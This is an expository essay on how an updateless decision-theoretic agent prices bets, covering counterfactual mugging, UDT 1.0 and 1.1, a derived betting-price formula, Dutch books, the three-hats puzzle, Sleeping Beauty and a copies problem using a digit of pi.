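# How an updateless agent should bet when its hypotheses are logically correlated

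## Policies, priors and bets

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. The usual method is to give each possible outcome a utility (a number for how much the agent values it), weight each utility by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the highest total, called its expected utility. The method does not specify which probabilities to use, but most decision theorists use the agent's latest ones, revised on everything it has observed so far. An agent that picks the best act by these revised probabilities is called updateful.

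Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), on the forum LessWrong, gave a different answer, which soon became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). An updateless agent compares policies, which are rules that assign an action to every observation it might make. It ranks them using its prior, the probabilities it had before the observation, and follows the best policy even after the observation has come in. This makes no difference to most everyday choices, but it can make a large difference to bets. Philosophers have long inferred an agent's beliefs from the prices at which it will bet, but an updateless agent can have reasons to buy a bet that are unrelated to whether the bet will win.

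### Credences, tickets and Dutch books

A credence is the degree of belief an agent has in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. To tie credences to behaviour, take a ticket that pays 1 if a stated proposition is true and nothing if it is false. An agent that buys the ticket at price q ends up with 1 − q if the proposition is true and with −q if it is false. If its credence in the proposition is c, the purchase has an expected value of

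c(1 − q) − (1 − c)q = c − q

so buying is worthwhile at any price below c. Call the highest price at which an agent will buy such a ticket its betting price. For the agent just described, betting price and credence are the same number. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and identified the two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* recounts.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. It regards 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket on either outcome, so a bookmaker sells it both for 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent gets 1 back and loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker could instead buy both tickets from the agent for 0.80 and collect 1. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, where each bet is acceptable to the agent but together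 they lose money in every world of a stated set. Here the set contains the world with rain and the world without.

The example generalises. Betting prices that break any axiom of probability expose the agent to a Dutch book, and Lehman and Kemeny each proved in 1955 that prices that obey the axioms do not, at least with finitely many bets. Many philosophers conclude that rational credences must obey the axioms too. That conclusion assumes that an agent's betting prices match its credences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways this assumption can fail. For instance, an agent that expects a prize for posting incoherent odds has a good reason to post them whatever it believes about the weather. Side payments like this are harder to dismiss as contrived when the agent is updateless, because they can occur in worlds that the agent already knows are not its own.

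### Counterfactual mugging

The clearest example of this is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), posted on LessWrong on 19 March, five months before Dai's post. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) retells it with smaller sums. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads, and pays the agent $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $10.

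An updateful agent refuses to pay. It has seen heads, so its credence in tails is now 0 and it gives the $100 no weight. It expects paying only to lose it $10. Nesov also ruled out the obvious other reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to build, and it learned of the game and the result of the toss at the same time, so it could not have committed to paying beforehand.

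Under the prior the comparison comes out the other way:

| Policy | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$10 | +$100 | +$45 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The updateless agent therefore hands over the $10, in full knowledge that it will get nothing for it. (In Nesov's original the sums are $100 and $10,000, and the policy of paying is worth $4,950.)

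The argument against paying is simple and appealing: the coin has landed, and in the only world left the payer is poorer. The argument for paying starts from what the agents who refuse would have wanted earlier. The two leading updateful theories are causal decision theory, on which an agent counts only what its act brings about, and evidential decision theory, on which it also counts what its act is evidence for. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum's wiki, points out that followers of both refuse once they have seen heads, but would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. For the evidential agent, that means before it sees the coin. The causal agent has to be asked before Omega examines it, since nothing it does after that can affect the prediction. Both agents therefore have preferences that conflict over time, because they would gladly commit in advance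 to a payment they later refuse to make.

That is a real defect, though one could reply that it only shows the value of being able to bind oneself in advance. A symmetric variant makes a stronger case against refusing. Suppose Omega asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $100 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to end up $90 ahead, while one that always refuses is certain to get nothing. In the original case, the refuser does better than the payer if the coin lands heads, but here it does worse however the coin lands.

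A reader of Nesov's post raised a different worry by imagining "No-mega", who rewards exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Suppose that No-mega pays $100, and that under the prior the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. Paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − p) and refusing is worth 100p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. (Another reader derived the same threshold from stakes in the same ratio.) This doesn't refute the updateless policy, but it shows that the decision to pay depends heavily on the prior. An agent that thought the two beings equally likely, and had to choose its policy before knowing which it would meet, should refuse. The standard case takes Omega and its rules as given and leaves only the coin uncertain.

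### Two versions of UDT

Dai treated the agent as an algorithm that takes all of the agent's memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The agent considers what would follow from each possible output, everywhere that the output matters. In the mugging, the output is the agent's reply to Omega if the coin lands heads, and Omega's prediction depends on the same output if it lands tails. The output "pay" lowers the agent's balance in the first case and raises it in the second. Both cases count because the agent never sets the probability of tails to zero.

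Demski and colleagues put this first version, now called UDT 1.0, into a compact formula. Write π for the agent's own policy, o for what it has observed, u for its utility, and E for an expectation under the prior. Then, with slightly simplified notation:

π(o) = argmaxₐ E[ u | π(o) = a ]

When a UDT 1.0 agent observes o, it takes the action a with the highest expected utility, conditional on the agent responding to o with a. An updateful evidential agent would use nearly the same formula, but would also condition on the observation o.

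The expectation hides a good deal of work. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, spelled it out. The agent needs a function M that takes an input x, an output y and a complete history h of the worlds it cares about, and returns the probability of h if the agent were to answer x with y. The agent gives each output the score

EUₓ(y) = Σₕ M(x, y, h) · U(h)

and returns the output with the highest score. Dai called M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and did not explain how to build one.

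UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, but good responses to different observations sometimes have to be coordinated. Dai noticed this flaw himself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks the agent to press either a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these payoffs on both occasions.

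Pressing green twice is best. But suppose a UDT 1.0 agent at the second request assigns probability g to the other press being green, whatever it presses now. Pressing green is worth 10g and pressing red is worth 5(1 − g), so it presses red if g is less than 1/3. An agent whose prior is pessimistic about its own behaviour can therefore end up with only $5, even though it applies the formula correctly at both requests. This problem arises only because the agent can tell the two requests apart. If the experimenter had not told the agent which request it was facing, a single choice would have fixed both presses, and UDT 1.0 would have chosen green.

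Dai's repair, which he published in February 2010 as UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole policy in one step:

π = argmaxᵨ E[ u | π = ρ ]

Here ρ ranges over all the available policies. In the two-button case there are four: (green, green) is worth $10, (red, red) is worth $5, and the other two are worth $0. The agent picks (green, green) and then looks up the output that policy assigns to the request it is facing. In McAllister's notation, the score is EU(f) = Σₕ M(f, h) · U(h), where f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. The agent uses the actual input only after it has chosen f.

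Demski and colleagues think UDT 1.1 is unrealistic for powerful agents, because no such agent could work out its response to every possible observation in one enormous computation. They see more promise in UDT 1.0 for that reason. This objection matters little in a betting problem with two or three possible observations.

The general idea of choosing policies predates 2009. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994 and to a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. They also give a short argument for it. An agent that selects policies can always act as if it had updated on its observations, since that is one of its available policies, but an agent that updates cannot always act as if it had selected a policy.

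An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In an example from Dai, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn with five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, so after one red ball the agent says 4/9, as a Bayesian would. Demski and colleagues split the prior expectation into branches, one for each thing the agent might observe. If the agent's response in one branch doesn't affect the value of the other branches or the probability of any branch, its best response there is the one an updateful agent would give.

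Their biased-coin version of the mugging shows that the agent should use evidence only when Omega's prediction depends on it in the same way as the agent's choice does. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should estimate the bias from them and pay only if its estimated probability of heads is below 10/11, the point at which a $10 loss on heads balances a $100 gain on tails. If Omega instead pays out with a probability equal to the agent's total chance of paying, taken over all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what the practice tosses show.

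### Mathematical facts in place of coins

So far the uncertainty has been about a coin, but agents are also unsure about things that no observation could settle. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth follows from what the agent already accepts, but which it has not worked out. For example, someone who accepts the rules of arithmetic may not know whether a certain forty-digit number is prime, although the rules determine the answer. UDT needs an account of logical uncertainty. According to LessWrong's page, an agent that weighs its possible responses across many worlds does not yet know what it will do in all of them, and what it will do is a fact about its own algorithm's output. Dai left the problem of logical uncertainty open in 2009, and in 2025 Demski and colleagues, who prefer the term "computational uncertainty", were still offering conjectures about how to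 solve it.

A logical coin is a mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss, such as whether some digit of pi, far beyond any the agent has calculated, is even or odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent may reasonably have a credence of ½ in each, as it would with a real coin. But a real coin that landed heads could have landed tails, whereas if the digit is even, a world in which it is odd contains a contradiction. It is much less clear that an agent should give up money for what would have happened in such a world. Nesov himself raised this version of the mugging in September 2009.

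With either kind of coin, an updateless agent's credences alone may not determine how much it pays. In the original mugging, the agent has seen heads and is certain of it, yet paying is still a better policy than refusing if Omega raises its request from $10 to any amount below $100. That limit comes from the world where the coin landed tails, not from the agent's beliefs about how the coin landed. The same can happen with an ordinary bet. If someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if a stated proposition is true, and in some other possible world the agent gains or loses according to whether it would buy, then the most it should pay depends on those gains and losses as well as on the chance that the ticket wins.

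## How an agent that chooses policies prices a single bet

Suppose an agent observes o, and a bookmaker then offers it a ticket at price q that pays 1 if a proposition H is true. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the agent cares only about money and values every extra dollar equally. An updateless agent compares two policies, which differ only in whether it buys the ticket after observing o.

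### The price formula

The possible worlds divide into those where the agent sees o and those where it does not. Where it sees o, the policy of buying makes it richer by 1 − q if H is true and poorer by q if H is false. Weighted by the prior P, this comes to

P(o and H)(1 − q) − P(o and not H)q = P(o)(P(H|o) − q)

Here P(H|o) is the probability of H given o, which is P(o and H) divided by P(o).

Where the agent does not see o, it never gets the offer, but its policy can still affect how much money it has. For example, someone in one of those worlds might predict what the agent would do on seeing o, and reward or fine it accordingly. Let D(w) be the difference that the policy of buying makes to the agent's wealth in world w, and let K be the sum of these differences, weighted by the prior:

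K = Σ P(w) · D(w), over the worlds w where the agent does not see o

The policy of buying is better than the policy of not buying if

P(o)(P(H|o) − q) + K > 0

and solving for q gives the agent's betting price:

betting price = P(H|o) + K/P(o)

The first term is the credence in H that an updateful agent with the same prior would have after seeing o. The second term corrects for what the policy does elsewhere. For a given K, the correction is larger when o is unlikely, because the agent then rarely pays for the ticket.

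Suppose a barometer falls with probability 0.4, and the probability of rain is 0.75 if it falls and 0.25 if it does not. After a fall, a bookmaker offers the agent a ticket on rain. If nothing else depends on the purchase, the agent will pay up to 0.75. Now suppose a predictor pays the agent r whenever the barometer does not fall, provided the agent would have bought the ticket after a fall. Then K = 0.6r, and the betting price is 0.75 + 0.6r/0.4 = 0.75 + 1.5r.

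| Reward r when the barometer does not fall | K | Betting price after a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.05 |
| −0.60 (a fine) | −0.36 | −0.15 |

The prices in the last two rows cannot be credences because they fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With a reward of 0.20, the agent will pay 1.05 for a ticket that pays at most 1. With a fine of 0.60, it would take the ticket only if the bookmaker paid it at least 0.15.

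Selling works the same way, with K replaced by K′, the prior-weighted change that the policy of selling makes in worlds without o. The lowest price at which the agent will sell the ticket is P(H|o) − K′/P(o). When both corrections are 0, the highest buying price and the lowest selling price are equal. But if the predictor pays 0.10 to buyers and nothing to sellers, the agent will buy the rain ticket at anything up to 0.90 and sell it at anything down to 0.75. The agent then has no single fair price of the kind de Finetti identified with a degree of belief.

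The formula treats K as a fixed number. If what happens elsewhere depends on the price q, as it can when several people get the same offer, then K also depends on q and we have to solve the inequality again.

### When the price equals the credence

If K is 0, the betting price is P(H|o), and the updateless agent bets the same way an updateful one would, as it did with the draws from Dai's urn.

K must be 0 if every payoff depends only on what the agent does at the observation it actually makes. This condition excludes predictors who respond to what the agent would have done on seeing something else. K can also be 0 by coincidence, if a reward in one world cancels a fine in another. The derivation also assumes that the choice of policy does not change the probability that the agent sees o or that H is true.

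Dai had already made the same point about ignoring unaffected worlds in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where he treated a world as a program that may call the agent's decision algorithm. Some programs never call the algorithm with the input the agent has just received, and do not depend on the algorithm's output in any other way. The agent can leave these programs out of its calculation without setting their probabilities to 0 and scaling up the rest. A Bayesian does this scaling by dividing by P(o). If K is 0, the division cannot change the decision, since P(o)(P(H|o) − q) is positive whenever P(H|o) is above q, however small P(o) is. If K is not 0, the size of P(o) matters because it determines how much weight the ticket gets relative to the effects elsewhere.

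Conditionalization is the rule of moving from P(H) to P(H|o) on learning o. One of the classical arguments for it concerns plans rather than single choices. Brown (1976) proved in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility* that if an agent expects to learn something before it acts, no plan has higher expected utility by its present credences than planning to conditionalize.

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013), a post on the blog M-Phi, sets out the proof. The agent knows that it will learn exactly one proposition from a list of mutually exclusive ones that cover every possibility. It will then pick the act with the highest expected utility by whatever credences it has at that point. All it chooses now is the rule that will set those credences. Let U(a, w) be the utility of act a in world w. For each proposition E that it might learn, let a* be the act it would pick if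 it conditionalized and let a be the act it would pick under some other rule. Since a* is the best act by the conditional probabilities,

Σ P(w|E) · U(a*, w) ≥ Σ P(w|E) · U(a, w), over the worlds w where E is true

Multiplying both sides by P(E) turns every P(w|E) into P(w). Summing the inequalities over the propositions on the list then gives the prior expected utility of conditionalizing on the left and that of the other rule on the right. The inequality is strict if, for some proposition on the list, conditionalizing selects a uniquely best act and the other rule selects a different one.

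The barometer example illustrates the theorem. Suppose the bookmaker offers the rain ticket at 0.60 whatever the barometer does, and there is no predictor. A conditionalizer buys only after the barometer falls, a policy worth 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.06. Never buying is worth 0, always buying is worth −0.15, and buying only when the barometer does not fall is worth −0.21. An agent that kept its original credence of 0.45 in rain would never buy the ticket and would miss the expected gain of 0.06.

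The condition that K is 0 is built into the notation, because U(a, w) depends on the act that the agent performs in w and not on what it would have done had it learned something else. If utilities did depend on that, the last step of the proof would fail. Picking the best act for each E separately would not guarantee the best total, because the act picked for one E could change the utilities in worlds where a different E is true. So Brown's theorem can't settle the dispute between updateful and updateless agents, since it applies only where they bet alike.

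### A ticket that cannot win

Counterfactual mugging is the purchase of a ticket that is worthless where the agent buys it. Suppose that after the coin lands heads, Omega offers the agent a ticket that pays out if the coin landed tails. The probability of tails given heads is 0, so the first term of the formula vanishes. But the policy of buying brings the agent $100 in the tails world, which has a prior probability of ½, so K is 50. P(o) is also ½, and the betting price is

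0 + 50/½ = $100

A less reliable Omega would make K smaller and lower the price.

The second term can become extreme when the coin is biased towards tails. If the coin lands heads with probability p, K is 100(1 − p) and the agent will pay up to 100(1 − p)/p after heads. At p = 1/11 that is $1,000, ten times what Omega would have paid it after tails.

*SUDT*, a LessWrong post that presents a simplified version of UDT, describes a coin with a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega lets the agent choose between bringing about a very good future for humanity and destroying the world. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have brought about the good future only if it predicted that the agent would choose destruction after heads. The post recommends choosing destruction after heads, because that policy gives the good future a prior probability of 0.999. If the good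 future has a utility of 1 and destruction a utility of 0, then K is 0.999 and P(o) is 0.001, so the agent would give up as much as 999 units of utility to follow this policy, and here it has to give up only 1.

Few people would find that choice easy with the coin in front of them. But the arithmetic is the same as in the original mugging, so anyone who pays Omega $10 there but refuses here needs a reason other than the formula. One possible reason is that the agent cares less about the tails world than the prior implies, which raises the question of what the numbers in the prior represent.

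### What the price measures

An observer who knows only an agent's betting price cannot work out its credence. A price of 0.90 for the rain ticket could come from a credence of 0.90 with K at 0, or from a credence of 0.75 with K at 0.15 because a predictor rewards the purchase elsewhere. More offers can help. If the predictor pays the same reward for buying any ticket, the agent will pay 0.15 for a ticket that cannot win, and subtracting this from 0.90 gives the credence of 0.75. The observer can rely on this subtraction only if they already know that K is the same for both tickets. The same agent will pay 0.40 for a ticket on no rain, so its prices for rain and no rain add up to 1.30.

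Philosophers have long known that prices can differ from credences for other reasons. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, begins examining the Dutch book argument by assuming that only payoffs in gold matter in the betting situation, and that an ounce of gold is worth the same on top of large winnings as on top of large losses. David Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, uses hyperinflation to show what happens when such assumptions fail. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.10 in hyperinflation, which would leave a dollar buying only a tenth of what it buys now. A ticket that pays a dollar if hyperinflation happens is then worth about 1 cent to them, rather than 10 cents.

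Matolcsi tries to repair the betting definition of probability by changing the prize. The bettor chooses whether a happy planet, far away and unaffected by anything on Earth, will appear if there is hyperinflation or if a random number comes out below 0.10. Someone who is indifferent between the two has a credence of 0.10 in hyperinflation. This deals with inflation, but it would not deal with K. In counterfactual mugging, money is all that matters and every dollar counts equally in every world, yet the price is still $100 for a ticket with no chance of winning. The gap comes from how Omega responds to the policy of buying, and a different prize would not change that response. Matolcsi thinks the repair fails for other reasons. For example, if the question is whether we live in a simulation, it is unclear whether the planet should appear inside or outside it. He concludes that no definition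 of probability by betting works in full generality.

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it, would do without probabilities. In a comment on Demski's post *Complete Class* (2018), he described agents that have only a utility function over combined outcomes, each of which lists what happens in every possible world. In the mugging, paying gives the list (−$10 if heads, +$100 if tails) and refusing gives ($0, $0), and the agent prefers one list to the other. It needs no rule for updating, because it ranks whole lists and a coin toss does not change them. Dai's original proposal already allowed any utility function over lists of histories, with one history for each program. He noted that such a function reduces to probabilities and a separate utility for each world if the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another.

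The price formula relies on that kind of independence because it adds gains and losses across worlds. If the agent values a list at *a* times the money it has after heads plus *b* times the money it has after tails, it will pay Omega up to 100*b*/*a*. Its behaviour reveals only the ratio of *a* to *b*, so setting both to ½, rather than to some other equal values, is a convention. An agent that judges every list by its worst entry will pay Omega nothing, because paying *q* makes its worst entry −*q* and refusing makes it 0. This agent still takes the tails world into account, but it doesn't add the gain there to the loss after heads.

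There is an argument that an agent choosing policies should maximise a weighted sum of value across worlds. Demski considers an agent with three options in two possible worlds. The first option is worth 2 in both worlds, the second is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and the third is worth 10 in the first world and 1 in the second. An agent that compares options by their worst outcome picks the first. But tossing a fair coin between the other two has an expected value of 5.5 in each world, which is better than 2. The complete class theorem generalises this result. If there are finitely many worlds and acts, and random mixtures are allowed, then any policy that can't be improved on in one world without doing worse in another maximises a weighted sum across worlds, for some set of weights.

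So an agent that begins without probabilities acts as if it had weights on worlds, but the theorem doesn't show that those weights are beliefs. Demski runs the same proof with people in place of worlds, and there the weights describe how much each person counts in a group's decision. Jessica Taylor, commenting on the post as jessicata, added that a weighted sum may only rationalise a choice the agent made in some other way, and Demski largely agreed. This happens in his own example, where the agent that looks at the worst entry chooses the even mixture. Equal weights are consistent with that choice, but they also give 5.5 to each of the two options in the mixture, so they can't explain why the agent preferred the mixture to either of them.

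If the weights need not be beliefs, they might be a kind of concern. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) compares four readings of the probabilities that an agent assigns to possible worlds:

1. Only one world is real, and they are beliefs about which one it is.
2. All the worlds are real, and they are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
3. Some worlds are more real than others, and they measure how real each one is.
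4. All the worlds are real, and they measure how much the agent cares about each.

Dai finds all four readings difficult because a prior should represent complete ignorance, yet any particular prior contains information that has to come from somewhere. He leans towards the fourth because this problem is least serious there. People are allowed to have arbitrary values, whereas an arbitrary belief looks like a mistake. Demski has called the weights in this reading a "caring measure".

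This reading explains the $100. When the agent sees heads, it learns which world it is in but gains no reason to care less about what happens in the other one. P(o) measures how much the agent cares about the worlds where it pays, and K measures the gains in other worlds, weighted by how much it cares about those worlds. The betting price balances the two.

Some readers objected that this makes belief too easy. One asked why, if the weights are a matter of taste, people shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything turns out well. The reply in the thread was that people don't choose what they care about in this way, just as they don't make themselves happy by assigning infinite utility to everything. Someone convinced that every possible world is real would probably still not put all their money into lottery tickets, which suggests that they already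 care more about simple, orderly worlds. I think this answers the worry about what people would do, but it does less to show that someone with the wishful prior would be making an error. On Dai's reading, it is hard to say what the error would be.

The same difficulty arises for an agent that cares only about its own world. A commenter on *SUDT* pointed out that if the agent gives no value to what happens in worlds it does not inhabit, it should refuse the mugging. Its gains elsewhere count for nothing in the formula, so K is 0. The post's author accepted that such an agent should refuse, since a decision theory should not dictate values, but doubted that this was anyone's considered utility function. The function seems to build updating into the agent's utilities, but it differs from updating when the agent's choice determines whether it exists. The selfish utility function then needs a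 value for not existing, and updating has no corresponding number. Another commenter was less sure that UDT gets the mugging right, and thought it hard to say until we understand whether selfishness is a mistake.

An agent can also use its prior to choose policies without treating a betting price as a degree of belief. Demski warns in *Complete Class* that belief is "not literally the same thing as willingness to bet". *SUDT* applies this distinction to the mugging. On seeing heads, the agent should update its opinion about the coin, but using the updated probability to calculate expected utility gives the wrong choice. Matolcsi disagrees, at least about what the word "probability" adds. He thinks that even anticipating an event is a bet, in which one stakes time on thinking through its consequences. A reader of *Probabilities are not the right concept* replied that winning hypothetical bets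 and measuring how likely something is are different concepts.

The price formula is a reason to keep an updateless agent's probabilities separate from its betting prices, because the agent needs P(H|o) before it can work out its price. After seeing heads, it will pay $100 for Omega's worthless ticket, but it will pay nothing for an ordinary ticket on tails offered by a passer-by who knows nothing of Omega. Anyone who infers the agent's probability for tails from the first price will therefore predict the second price wrongly.

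There is also a way to justify the credence without any bets. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, argue that conditionalizing is the rule with the highest expected epistemic utility, which can be a measure of how accurate the agent's credences are. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. After the barometer falls, a credence of x in rain has an expected inaccuracy of

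0.75(1 − x)² + 0.25x²

This has its minimum, 0.1875, at x = 0.75. It is 0.21 at x = 0.90, the betting price when the predictor pays 0.10. An agent that used its betting price as its probability would therefore be less accurate in expectation, even though it is right to pay that price.

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* points out that the proof follows Brown's step by step. It needs a matching condition, which is that a rule's inaccuracy in a world depends only on the credences the agent adopts in that world. Suppose Omega used the credence the agent would adopt after heads to decide how much evidence to show the agent after tails. The plan with the greatest expected accuracy under the prior might then include a credence after heads that the agent knew to be wrong.

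## The same bet offered to several people or several awakenings

So far each bet has had one buyer, who buys at most once in any world. But a bookmaker can make the same offer to several people who share their winnings, or repeat it to someone who cannot remember the earlier offers. One policy then covers several decisions, and it may lead to more purchases in some worlds than in others. An agent that ignores this and prices each ticket by its credence can lose money for certain, even if nothing is wrong with the credence.

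### Three hats

*The Puzzle of the Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2010) describes three players who each receive a hat in the dark. Each hat is black or white with equal probability, independently of the others. A bookmaker sells one ticket that pays $4 if the hats are not all the same colour. Six of the eight possible combinations contain both colours, so the ticket wins with probability 3/4. The players want to maximise their total winnings, so they are willing to buy it for $3.

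When the lights go on, each player sees the other two hats but not their own. At least one player always sees two hats that match. The ticket wins only if that player's own hat is the other colour, so their credence that it wins is now 1/2 and $2 looks like a fair price. The bookmaker offers to buy one ticket back for $2, picking a seller at random if several players volunteer.

| | Hats differ | Hats all match |
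|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket for $3 | +$1 | −$3 |
| Sell a ticket for $2 | −$2 | +$2 |
| Total for the players | −$1 | −$1 |

The players lose $1 either way, although each of them has the right credence and wants the group to do well. What the seller has overlooked is the chance of being the one who sells. Suppose everyone who sees a matching pair volunteers. If the hats differ, only the player with the odd hat sees a matching pair, so the bookmaker is certain to buy from that player. If the hats all match, all three volunteer and each has a 1/3 chance of making the sale. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the hats differ, given that this player makes the sale, is

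(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓) = 3/4

A player who allows for this will not sell below $3, and the bookmaker's certain profit disappears.

Comparing policies gives the same answer without Bayes' theorem. If everyone who sees a matching pair volunteers at price q, the group sells exactly one ticket in every world. It receives q and expects to pay out $3, so q must be at least $3.

This depends on the bookmaker buying only one ticket. If the bookmaker bought from every volunteer, the group would sell one ticket when the hats differ and three when they match, with an expected gain of

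¾(q − 4) + ¼ × 3q = 1.5q − 3

The lowest acceptable price would then be $2, which matches the credence of a player who sees a matching pair. There would be no Dutch book either, because the group would end up $3 ahead whenever the hats matched.

The figure of 3/4 also assumes that everyone who sees a matching pair volunteers, and at $2 rational players would not. Bovens and Rabinowicz look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. Suppose each of the others volunteers with probability p on seeing a matching pair. For a player who sees one, volunteering is worth 0 to the group, since a $2 gain and a $2 loss are equally likely. Holding back avoids the loss if the hats differ, and if they match, another player may still make the profitable sale. So holding back is worth

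½ × 2 × (1 − (1 − p)²) = p(2 − p)

which is positive unless p is 0. If all three players have to use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is that nobody sells.

The bookmaker could raise the offer to $8/3 and still make a guaranteed profit if someone always sold. The players' best reply is to volunteer to sell only some of the time. Under the prior, volunteering with probability p is worth −p + ⅔(1 − (1 − p)³), which reaches a maximum of about $0.14 at p ≈ 0.29. Always volunteering loses $0.33 on average. Bovens and Rabinowicz get the same 0.29 by calculating the equilibrium from the viewpoint of a player who has already seen a matching pair. If the players could confer beforehand, they could do better by naming one of them as the only possible seller, which is worth $0.33.

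### Sleeping Beauty

In Adam Elga's Sleeping Beauty problem (2000), researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this but cannot tell one awakening from another. When she wakes, what credence should she have that the coin landed heads?

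Halfers, who answer 1/2, point out that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she seems to learn nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders answer 1/3. Elga argues for this by first supposing that someone tells Beauty it is Monday. She was going to wake on Monday whichever way the coin landed, so her credence in heads should then be 1/2. If she learns instead that the coin landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. So heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday all have the same probability, 1/3.

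Now suppose that a bookmaker offers Beauty a ticket at every awakening, at price q, that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If her policy is to buy, she buys one losing ticket after heads and two winning tickets after tails. The policy is worth

½(−q) + ½ × 2(1 − q) = 1 − 3q/2

so she should pay up to 2/3. This calculation uses the chance of tails as it stood on Sunday and the number of tickets she would buy in each world. It does not use her credence on waking, so halfers and thirders can both accept it.

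More generally, let N(w) be the number of tickets that a policy buys in world w. If the agent values the total gain and its policy has no other effects, the betting price is

Σ P(w)N(w), over the worlds where the ticket wins, divided by Σ P(w)N(w), over all worlds

For Beauty, this is (½ × 2)/(½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 2/3. In the hats puzzle, the group sells one ticket in every world, so N(w) is always 1 and the price stays at the prior probability of 3/4.

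Adding up the gains is natural if Beauty thinks of Monday and Tuesday as two days of her own life, but she might not. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, derives the price of 2/3 and then works out how it changes with what she cares about:

| What Beauty cares about | Betting price for tails |
|---|---|
| A single cause to which all her winnings go | 2/3 |
| The total welfare of her awakened selves | 2/3 |
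| Their average welfare | 1/2 |
| Herself, identified by her body | 2/3 |
| Herself, identified by her psychology | 1/2 |

If she cares about the average, the two gains of 1 − q after tails average to 1 − q, so she compares an expected gain of ½(1 − q) with an expected loss of ½q and stops buying at 1/2. Including other people in the average raises the most she will pay. With one other person it is 4/7, with ten about 0.65, and it approaches 2/3 as the number grows.

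The selfish cases are easier to follow in a variant where the researchers create one person after heads and two after tails. A person who cares only about their own body has a 1/4 prior probability of existing after heads and losing q, and a 1/2 prior probability of existing after tails and gaining 1 − q, so they break even at a price of 2/3. A person who also identifies with whichever copy exists after heads has a 1/2 probability of losing q, so they will pay only up to 1/2.

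All these calculations assume that Beauty's awakened selves choose alike. For agents that are not exact copies, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions they could reach, and calls it self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make it true. "We will decide alike" is self-confirming for identical agents, but "we will decide differently" is not, because identical agents who believe it will still decide alike. An agent following anthropic decision theory adopts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given those linkings, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds, such as 1/2 for each side of the coin. Armstrong describes the theory as a version of UDT for problems about copies and repeated awakenings.

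### One answer from eighteen copies

Sleeping Beauty buys a ticket at every awakening, but in a case Eliezer Yudkowsky posed to LessWrong readers, many copies of an agent decide a single trade together. The experimenter uses a binary digit of pi as a logical coin. If the digit is 1, the experimenter creates 18 copies of the agent in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0, 2 are in green rooms and 18 in red. The experimenter then asks every copy in a green room whether to pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. The trade happens only if they all say yes. The agent cares equally about all its copies, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

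| Digit | Copies in green rooms | Copies in red rooms | Total effect of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 18 − 6 = +$12 |
| 0 | 2 | 18 | 2 − 54 = −$52 |

Before the experiment, the agent calculates that a policy of saying yes is worth ½ × $12 − ½ × $52 = −$20, so it wants its copies to refuse. Green rooms are nine times as common if the digit is 1, so a copy that wakes in one raises its credence that the digit is 1 to 0.9. It then calculates that the trade is worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60 and says yes, as does every other copy in a green room.

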